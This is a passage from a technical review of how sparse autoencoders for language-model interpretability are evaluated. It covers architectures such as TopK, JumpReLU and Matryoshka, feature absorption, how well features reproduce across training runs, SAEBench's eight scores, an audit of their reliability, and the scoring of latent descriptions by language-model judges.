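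The TopK design of Gao and colleagues is simpler. It keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and the researcher sets L0 directly. Its curve was better than the standard ReLU design's and roughly level with Gated's. It also disturbed the language model's predictions less than other designs with the same squared error, which is a good reason to measure both squared error and the effect on predictions.

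JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 while an input of 0.6 remains 0.6. A standard ReLU latent could set the 0.4 to 0 only by subtracting at least 0.4 from every input, which would reduce the 0.6 to 0.2 or less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a Gated autoencoder whose two parts share their weights is mathematically a JumpReLU autoencoder.

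A better curve soon became a standard reason for choosing a design. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, adopted TopK partly because it did better on "canonical metrics such as the sparsity-fidelity trade-off".

Later tests largely supported the move away from the standard design. In June 2024 Anthropic reproduced the gains for Gated and TopK, then had people rate 100 latents without knowing which autoencoder each came from. The ratings showed no discernible difference in quality. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". They found that the standard ReLU design recovered the least loss and also came last on four of their other tests, so a better curve did go along with better results elsewhere. It was a less reliable guide among the newer designs, where Matryoshka had a worse curve than TopK but did better on several other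 tests.

### How an autoencoder can score well and explain little

Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that a perfect score could be worthless. If a dictionary were unlimited and had a latent pointing in every possible direction, the autoencoder could reconstruct any activation by switching on the one latent that points the same way. L0 would be 1 and the error would be zero. But each latent would stand for a single direction of activation, so a researcher would learn nothing about what different activations have in common.

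Real dictionaries are finite, but pressure towards the same result already distorts them. The best-known case is **feature absorption**. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word snake" as two directions at right angles, both present at strength 1 when the token is "snake". An autoencoder with one latent for each property needs both latents on that token. Since "snake" always starts with S, training can instead turn the snake latent to point halfway between the two directions. That latent alone, at strength 1.41, then reconstructs the activation exactly. The number of active latents falls from two to one and the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, with no increase in error.

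But the "starts with S" latent is now inactive on "snake". Karvonen and colleagues describe the typical result as a latent that is active on perhaps 95% of tokens starting with S and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Someone who looks at the examples that activate it most strongly will label it "starts with S" and be wrong about the exceptions. The autoencoder with this misleading latent still gets the better result on the usual score.

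### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's researchers found another way to improve the score while making the features worse. *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), an informal collection of notes from Anthropic, describes an attempt by Adam Jermyn and three colleagues to fix shrinkage by changing the penalty. They replaced λ times a latent's strength with (A/B) tanh(B × strength), where A and B are constants. The tanh function rises steadily at first and then levels off. With A and B both set to 1, raising a latent's strength from 0 to 0.1 adds almost 0.1 to the penalty, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds less than 0.001. The penalty therefore pushes weak latents toward zero about as much as L1 does, but barely shrinks strong ones.

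As the researchers had hoped, the new autoencoders recovered more loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But the researchers found the features much harder to interpret. They traced this to a large number of latents that were active very often, in extreme cases on more than 10% of inputs.

L0 can't reveal this problem because it is an average. It equals the sum, over all latents, of the fraction of tokens on which each latent is active. An L0 of 40 could come from 4,000 latents that are each active on 1% of tokens, or from 80 latents that are each active on half of them. A latent that is active on half of all tokens is hard to describe usefully.

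The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several architectural changes without success, then put the idea aside. Olah and Jermyn later cited this study as a case in which their own statistics had misled them.

Anthropic softened its judgement a few months later. In its June comparison, it found that Gated and TopK autoencoders also had more latents that were frequently active than the standard design did. A standard autoencoder with an L0 of 38 had 360 latents active on more than one token in a thousand, while a Gated one with an L0 of 37 had 4,998. When TopK kept 100 latents per token, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. When it kept 20, the features were at least as good as standard ones. Anthropic concluded that the tanh results "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large dictionaries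 with few latents active at once. It inferred this from the other designs and reported no new experiment with the tanh penalty.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. If the autoencoder learns the features that a network really uses, a second run with a different seed should learn them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

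They first had to match the latents in one run to those in the other, since latents come in no particular order. They measured the similarity of two latents by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm then paired the latents to maximize their average similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

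By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in the other run was active on fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

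Designs with better reconstruction can even be less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if a latent with a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. On GPT-2, with about the same number of latents active, they found the following:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% |
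| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% |

The ranking by reconstruction is the exact reverse of the ranking by stability, but this doesn't hold everywhere. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared designs on DINOv2, a model that processes images, with about 32 latents active. TopK had the highest consistency between runs and tied with two other designs for the best reconstruction. It scored 0.90 for consistency, against 0.67 for Matryoshka, although the two explained nearly the same share of the variance (96% and 95%). *Position* (2025) also argues that high consistency is achievable with suitable choices of design and training, and gives TopK as an example. Its updated version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), recommends that researchers routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction.

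Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the disagreement between runs. Removing unstable latents barely worsened reconstruction, whereas removing far fewer stable ones worsened it much more. The unstable latents from different runs also covered much the same region of the space of activations, though they pointed in different directions. This suggests that different runs can represent much the same information with different latents. To check that this could happen in an autoencoder, the team made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

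*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that reconstruction error cannot settle which directions are right even in a very simple case. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction, v. Choose any direction u at right angles to v, and an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and build two latents:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

When both latents are active at equal strength, their parts along u cancel, so together they can reproduce any positive multiple of v exactly. A mirror-image pair reproduces the negative multiples. A different choice of u gives another perfect dictionary. If θ is close to 90 degrees, the latents in one dictionary are almost at right angles to those in the other, yet both dictionaries have an L0 of 2 and an error of zero. A single latent along v could replace the pair and reduce the L0 to 1, so a researcher who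 tried a sparser setting might find it. At a fixed L0 of 2, however, it scores no better than the pair.

Even the similarity between two runs needs a baseline, because a random direction will resemble at least one entry in a large dictionary to some extent by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares each measure of stability with its value for random dictionaries. With limited computing power for training, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. A researcher who stopped training at that point would have had a good reconstruction score, but another run would have reproduced the directions hardly more often than chance. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but similarity in when the latents were active and what they did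 lagged behind.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu reports that, for a small network trained on arithmetic with remainders, reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level and implies that random dictionaries scored about 0.30. Stability scores can also mislead, because when Liu restarted inactive latents, the similarity jumped to 0.888 by the 10th pass and then fell below what it would have been without the restarts.

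The amount of training data matters in much the same way. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought loss recovered close to the reference. But in one TopK-style design, only 2.2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference by Paulo and Belrose's test, compared with 28.9% after training on 50 million tokens.

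### What the score can be used for

The features may change from run to run, but the score changes little. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to numerical descriptions of places on the Earth's surface. The fraction of variance explained changed by less than 0.01 between seeds. The trained autoencoders also reconstructed the data better than every simpler method at every sparsity tested. The score can thus show that one method compresses a given set of activations better than another when both may use the same number of latents.

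One of those simpler methods shows why the score needs a baseline. Its dictionary had 1,024 fixed random directions, and the autoencoder learned only which 16 to use for each place. It still explained 78% of the variance in one dataset. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, explained 70% with 16 directions, but it had to use the same 16 for every place. Much of a respectable score can therefore come from being able to choose among many directions, whether or not they are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained on artificial data explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features the researchers had put in the data.

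Researchers also have to state which activations they measured so that others can repeat the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, leave out the marker at the start of each text and any activation more than ten times the reference length. Such choices can easily change the result, because an activation ten times as long as another adds a hundred times as much to the squared error if the autoencoder misses both by the same proportion. If two laboratories use the same model, layer, text and dictionary size, and treat unusual activations the same way, they should be able to agree on which design has the lower error with 50 latents active per token, though they may still disagree about what any of those latents represent.

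## SAEBench's eight scores and an audit of them

SAEBench reports a reconstruction score and seven others. To test the suite, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders, covering seven designs, each in three sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and at six levels of sparsity. They trained all of them on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using the middle layers of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Comparisons between autoencoders published by different groups are rarely this fair, because the training data usually differ.

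The eight scores cover four capabilities:

- reconstruction, measured by loss recovered
- interpretability, or how well a language model can predict from a written description when a latent will be active
- concept detection, measured by sparse probing and by a test for absorption
- feature disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate latents, measured by RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and a test of unlearning.

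Karvonen and colleagues report several scores because the field lacks "a single, ideal metric". They wanted the scores to measure properties that people who use autoencoders care about, and to be quick to compute. After setup, which takes just under two hours, most of the suite runs in about 65 minutes per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to detect some property of the text. An ordinary probe can use all of these numbers, but a sparse probe can use only k latents, and Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1. If one latent is enough to pick out biographies of nurses, the autoencoder has learned a separate latent for that concept without being trained on labels for it.

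To compute the score, researchers run 4,000 labelled biographies through the language model and the autoencoder, and average each latent's strength over the tokens of each biography. They keep the k latents whose average strength differs most between nurses and everyone else. They then fit a logistic regression, an equation that turns those k strengths into a probability that the person is a nurse. The score is the equation's accuracy on 1,000 new biographies. SAEBench repeats this for 35 classification tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying professions, languages, programming languages and news topics.

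On Gemma-2-2B, a probe that reads raw activation values instead of latents scored 0.65. All the autoencoders did clearly better, but their scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish between designs.

### RAVEL

SAEBench takes its next test from *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, 2024), in which Huang and colleagues compared five families of interpretability methods on the language model Llama2-7B. The test is whether someone can change one fact a model holds about a thing without changing the others.

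Gemma-2-2B will complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France", and will say that people in Paris speak French. Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Paris in Japan without changing the language. She uses the autoencoder to encode the token "Paris" from one prompt and "Tokyo" from another. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects the latents that seem to carry the country. She copies the strengths of those latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the altered latents into an activation and puts it back into the model. This is an interchange intervention on latents.

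The cause score measures how often the model now gives Japan as the country. The isolation score measures how often it still gives French as the language. The RAVEL score is the average of the two, computed on 3,000 further examples about cities and Nobel Prize winners.

The useful range of the average is quite short, from about 0.5 to 0.87. With perfect reconstruction, copying no latents would give a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, which average to about 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues used labelled examples to train a method to find the right directions for each attribute, and it scored 0.87.

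### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

Two of the remaining disentanglement tests come from an earlier paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. In it, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted SHIFT, in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task, and automated the person's part. Both tests set latents to zero. This is a demanding way to check whether a few latents hold a whole concept, because zeroing removes a concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Pushing one or two latents hard, by contrast, may be enough to change what a model does.

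For the first step of spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers deliberately train a biased probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can do this by detecting profession, gender or both. The researchers then test it on a balanced set that includes male nurses and female professors, where relying on gender causes mistakes.

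Next, they look for the latents that carry gender, using a second probe trained to detect it. Each latent gets an attribution score:

attribution = (d · p) × (average strength on one gender − average strength on the other)

Here d is the latent's direction and p is the list of weights in the gender probe. The product d · p measures how much the latent pushes that probe towards one answer, and the difference in brackets is near zero for latents that are equally active on both genders. The researchers set the n highest-scoring latents to zero and test the original classifier again. Its score is

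SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data − accuracy before)

If the biased probe gets 60% right, ablation raises this to 75%, and a probe trained on unbiased data gets 95%, the score is 15/35, or about 0.43. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the reviews, it uses whether the customer liked the product in place of gender.

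SCR needs data with two overlapping labels, which few datasets have. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a set of categories. The researchers train one probe for each of five professions, find the n latents that contribute most to the attorney probe, and set them to zero. If the attorney probe loses 20 points of accuracy and the other four lose 2 points on average, the result is the difference, 0.18. They do the same for each profession and average the results. A high score means each profession has latents of its own.

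Neither test has a natural value for n. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues kept raising n until the differences between autoencoders became statistically significant, and they called choosing the best value an open problem. In SAEBench they tried values from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, which is about as many latents as a person could inspect by hand.

### The design that won, and where it lost

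A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has smaller dictionaries inside its full one. For example, the first 2,048 latents reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 8,192, then all 32,768, and training minimises the sum of the three errors. The innermost dictionary has no room for rare details, so it tends to learn general concepts, and the later latents add specifics. This discourages absorption because, if "starts with S" is in the inner dictionary and "snake" is not, the inner dictionary still needs the "starts with S" latent to reconstruct the activation for "snake".

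In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead on SCR and absorption was 30 to 40%. On the project's web page, however, they are described only as "near best" on sparse probing. They did slightly worse on reconstruction, ranking fifth of the seven designs when fewer than 100 latents were active. Most of the other designs, which their inventors had introduced mainly to improve reconstruction, were often hard to tell apart on the new scores.

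The win holds only for about 40 to 200 active latents per token and is clearest in the largest dictionaries. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model that small may not represent concepts such as professions very well. This is plausible, but it would mean that an autoencoder's score depends partly on how well the language model represents the concepts being tested.

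Some of the results were reasons to be cautious about relying on SCR and TPP. The two tests are closely related, yet SCR scores were usually highest with 20 to 200 latents active, while TPP scores tended to be highest with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, and these got higher TPP scores than autoencoders trained on the real model. They warn against reading much into this because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy aren't comparable.

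The ranking has also changed before. In the December 2024 trial version, the standard ReLU design showed less absorption than the other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, it showed the most. They think the first result came from a large number of latents that were never active.

### Averaging the eight scores

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to average the eight scores into a ranking like GLUE's, because people want different things from an autoencoder and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Two invented autoencoders show how much the weights can affect the ranking. For simplicity, suppose that each autoencoder gets the same score on every metric within a capability.

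| Capability | Number of scores | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Concept detection | 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Disentanglement | 4 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| **Average of the four capabilities** | | **0.725** | **0.720** |
| **Average of the eight scores** | | **0.600** | **0.630** |

A wins if each capability counts equally, but B wins if each score counts equally. You could call either rule "equal weighting". Under the second, disentanglement makes up half the total because SAEBench has four tests for it, and adding a fifth would widen B's lead.

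Another problem is that sparse probing scores are bunched closely together while SCR scores are spread out, so SCR would have more influence on the ranking even if the two had equal weight. Rescaling each score to cover the same range would even out their influence, but it would also magnify the noise in the bunched scores.

### An audit by one of the authors

Reporting eight separate numbers avoids this problem, but each number still has to be sound. In May 2026 David Chanin, who is also an author of SAEBench, published an audit of its scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sets five requirements for a good score:

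- it should rise with the true quality of the autoencoder, wherever that is known
- it should rise during training
- it should come out the same when someone repeats the measurement with a different random seed
- it should separate autoencoders by much more than it wobbles from one moment in training to the next
- it should rank them the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as n in SCR.

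He applied these to sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and the automated interpretability score. He also included sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after publication, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the probe more carefully. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning because it requires a chat model. He could not test all five requirements on a single set of autoencoders, so he ran three tests.

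### Scoring one autoencoder five times

For the first test, Chanin took one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different seeds. The autoencoder never changed, so any difference between runs was noise. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. The last column shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level.

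| Score | Average | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

With 50 latents, TPP can hardly distinguish this autoencoder from one that scores zero. With 10 latents, its relative noise is even higher, at 39%, because the score is only 0.025.

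Expressing noise as a percentage of the average makes scores with a high average look steadier than they are. Sparse probing has about a quarter of SCR's relative noise, but two autoencoders must differ by slightly more on it than on SCR for the difference to stand out from the noise. The required difference, 0.035, is large for sparse probing because its scores fall in a narrow range.

RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each varied by nearly 0.02 from run to run, but their average, the RAVEL score, varied by only 0.001, so almost every gain in one must have come with an equal loss in the other. Perhaps this happened because the trained mask copied a few more latents in some runs than in others. Chanin recommends the average and advises against using either score alone.

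Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench score to be "deterministic and reproducible". Fixing the seed makes a score come out the same each time, but this only hides the noise, because another equally legitimate seed could give a different score.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two Matryoshka autoencoders and two BatchTopK autoencoders, a variant of TopK that distributes its active latents across many tokens at once. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and scored it at intervals. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved with training, but SCR and TPP did not reliably improve. When the test ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on for all four autoencoders.

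The result depends on n. TPP rose for all four with 10 latents and fell for all four with 50 or more. Even with 10 latents, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens on the two BatchTopK autoencoders. Someone using the usual setting on an ordinary design could therefore conclude that training was making the autoencoder worse.

Chanin found that these scores decline at some point after training has begun. That is a problem, but it doesn't quite support his further claim that the scores imply an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He left untrained autoencoders out of this analysis and calculated the trends only from 100 million tokens onwards. In a separate check, an autoencoder with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP with 10 latents, well below the trained one on SCR.

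This may also explain why the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, which introduced the scores, found instead that SCR and TPP rose on average during training. Its autoencoders trained for only about 200 million tokens and had reached 85% of their final SCR score after the first 20 million. Much of what the paper recorded was therefore the early rise, while most of Chanin's measurements came later in training. The two periods overlap a little, and TPP with 500 latents also fell in shorter runs by Chanin, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

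### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Large differences between designs are easy to detect, but a researcher trying to improve an autoencoder usually wants to compare two nearly identical versions. Chanin therefore trained four varieties of Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. He trained each variety three times from different random starts.

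He then divided the variation in each score into parts due to the variety, the random start, and differences between snapshots of one run. In simulations with pure noise, the variety accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined exceeded that 20% threshold. They were the RAVEL average, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and four measures that he groups under reconstruction. Three of those four overlap, because they measure how closely the reconstruction matches the activation in slightly different ways. The fourth is the share of latents that are ever active.

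For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each of the three random starts produced a different winner. Chanin doesn't count this as separate evidence, because three random picks from four varieties would all differ 38% of the time. But it illustrates how someone who trained each variety once could publish a winner that a different random start would have changed.

He also used rank correlations to check whether the scores agree with one another. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the autoencoders in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Among the scores that were not mostly noise, the average was +0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and +0.08 for the four similar ones. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was even negative, at −0.4. Each correlation is imprecise because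 it compares only four autoencoders. Still, scores that broadly agree only when the autoencoders are very different are little help to someone choosing between similar ones.

### Sixteen thousand known features

A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To check for that, Chanin needed autoencoders whose true quality he could calculate, which requires knowing the features in the data. He used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which defines 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of whichever features are present, about 34 at a time.

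Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the data resemble a language model's activations. Some features are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be present at once, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The autoencoders get only 4,096 latents, because a real language model presumably has more features than any autoencoder has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design which fails here is unlikely to work on a real model, since the data satisfy the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. None of the designs they tested recovered the features perfectly.

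Because the true features are known, Chanin could calculate an autoencoder's quality in two ways. One pairs each latent with a true feature and measures how closely their directions match. The other measures whether the latent is active when its feature is present and inactive otherwise. He trained 35 autoencoders on the data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of the probing tests. He accepted a score if it tracked either measure.

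Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with the match in direction was between +0.49 and +0.87, depending on the kind of concept. But it can't identify the best autoencoder on the simplest concepts, because nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 there, even though the average match in direction ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03 with the match in direction and −0.69 with the match in activity. Using 500 latents raised the correlation with the match in direction to +0.60, but the TPP score falls during training at that setting.

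SCR's correlation with autoencoder quality fell from +0.65 with 10 latents to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, or oracle, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin built the oracle by giving it the first 4,096 true features and the correct strength for each.

One possible reason, which Chanin doesn't test, is that ablating a fixed number of latents, n, penalises an autoencoder for concentrating a concept in fewer latents. If a single latent carries all the information about gender, ablating the top ten also removes nine others that may have been useful. An autoencoder that spreads gender over ten latents loses less. The same effect could make the score fall as training makes the latents more distinct, and it should get worse as n grows, as it did for SCR. It doesn't explain why TPP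 with 500 latents tracked the true directions better than TPP with 10.

### Why reconstruction error is so good at separating autoencoders

Reconstruction error separated autoencoders better than any other quality score. Across the four very different autoencoders, its spread was 14 times as large as its variation between snapshots. That ratio was between five and seven for sae-probes and less than two for automated interpretability. Reconstruction error also ranked the four similar varieties in the same order from all three random starts.

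This is not very surprising. Anyone can compute the error directly from a huge number of activations, without labelled texts, a probe that might train badly, a choice of concepts or a language model as judge. Training also minimises this error, so a change in training is likely to show up in it.

But reconstruction error ranked the varieties in order of how constrained they were. It was lowest with one inner dictionary, followed by two, three and four. Each added inner dictionary leaves the autoencoder less free to make the full reconstruction accurate. The error measures that loss of accuracy, but not whether the latents correspond better to real concepts, which is the reason for adding the constraint. Sae-probes with five latents also gave a consistent result from every start, but it ranked the variety with two inner dictionaries first, so two of the most dependable scores give different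 answers about which autoencoder is best.

The same pattern appears in artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered these features best despite poor reconstruction. A design called Matching Pursuit picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting it before choosing the next. This let it reconstruct activations with low error, even though it recovered the true features poorly.

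Its advantage comes from superposition. More than 16,000 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 768 dimensions, so any activation overlaps slightly with many features that aren't present. A flexible enough encoder can reduce its error by fitting these accidental overlaps. On a real language model, nobody would have a list of true features to check against, so the design would look like an improvement.

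### What the better scores miss

Chanin advises dropping SCR and TPP and reporting reconstruction, RAVEL, both forms of sparse probing and automated interpretability. This would leave fewer scores that depend on the decoder, and one of his own checks shows that three of the remaining scores barely change when the decoder is wrong. He shuffled the decoder of a public autoencoder so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. This made the autoencoder useless for reconstructing or editing anything, yet its sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and its scores on sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790.

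Those three tests depend only on when a latent is active, so the directions can be completely wrong without affecting them. SCR and TPP both fell to about zero, as they should have. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only audited score outside reconstruction that depends on the directions, and SAEBench's version of it works only on Gemma-2-2B.

The baselines are high as well. An autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents, scored about 0.74 on both forms of sparse probing. An autoencoder can therefore get most of the way from guessing to a good score without learning any features.

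Chanin is nonetheless optimistic, and writes that "SAE benchmarking is solvable". He has some evidence, since sae-probes measures much the same thing as the original sparse probing test and is several times less noisy with one latent. He attributes this mainly to using more datasets and fitting the probes more carefully, and thinks the other tests could improve in the same way. He would also like the latents for the interpretability score to no longer be chosen at random for each run. More data would reduce noise, but it wouldn't help a test that doesn't account for directions, or one that ranks a perfect autoencoder below imperfect ones.

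The audit has limits. All the training experiments used a single layer of one language model, with one random start for each of the four very different autoencoders. The similar autoencoders trained for 300 million tokens and might have improved with more training. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin couldn't test either on the artificial data. Results on that data can also depend on how it is set up. When he changed how often features occurred or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although each of those figures comes from just five trained autoencoders.

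The case for Matryoshka autoencoders is weaker after the audit but still fairly good. Two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP, and Chanin did not audit a third, absorption. On the other two, RAVEL and sparse probing, their lead may have been no more than a near tie. The artificial data support them independently, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately arranged most of the features in that data into trees, with general features above specific ones, and Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to learn that kind of structure. The artificial data can't show how far a language model's own features are arranged that way.

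## Scoring explanations with a language model

An autoencoder with 65,000 latents needs 65,000 descriptions, far more than people can write or check, so researchers use language models for both jobs. One model, the explainer, receives texts on which a latent is strongly active and writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. Another model, the judge, receives only that description and a set of texts, and predicts where the latent is active. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

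Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 for single neurons. In their way of scoring, called **simulation**, the judge predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. If a latent's real strengths on the four words "The Black Panthers marched" are 0, 9, 1 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 8, 4 and 0, the correlation is 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

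Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that need less, both with yes-or-no answers. In **detection**, the judge reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the latent. In **fuzzing**, certain words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description matches the right words within a text, while detection tests only whether it matches the right texts. SAEBench's automated score is a form of detection.

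### A latent for the word "Black"

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of latents with their descriptions and scores. For one latent from an early layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, the explainer gave the description "The color 'black' often describing or modifying a noun or a product". But the texts that activate it mention Stevenson's novel *The Black Arrow*, Black America, police killings of unarmed Black people, the Black Panthers and blackjack. The latent seems to respond to the word "Black" regardless of its meaning, so the description is wrong about most of these texts.

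The table shows how a detection test of this description might go. The active texts are modelled on the real ones, and the inactive texts and all the predictions are invented.

| Text | Latent active? | Judge's prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a review of *The Black Arrow* | yes | yes | yes |
| a forum on Black America | yes | yes | yes |
| a history of the Black Panthers | yes | yes | yes |
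| an advert for online blackjack | yes | no | no |
| a coat in very dark charcoal | no | yes | no |
| a recipe for lentil soup | no | no | yes |
| the opening hours of a tennis club | no | no | yes |
| the minutes of a school board | no | no | yes |

The judge is right six times out of eight, an accuracy of 75%. However, the inactive texts in a real test are usually chosen at random, and few random texts are about charcoal coats. Replacing the text about the coat with a bus timetable would raise the accuracy to seven out of eight without improving the description.

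The real description scored an AUROC of 0.993 on fuzzing. AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the judge only answers yes or no, and there are as many correct cases as incorrect ones, AUROC equals accuracy. The score is probably high because the judge only had to distinguish texts with "Black" marked from texts with some other word marked. A description containing the word "black" is enough for that, even if it is wrong about the meaning.

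### The same latent with different examples

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much a latent's score depends on the way researchers run the evaluation. They aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment, from autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and on the larger Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity, which measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

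- the text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the examples, with five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the latent most
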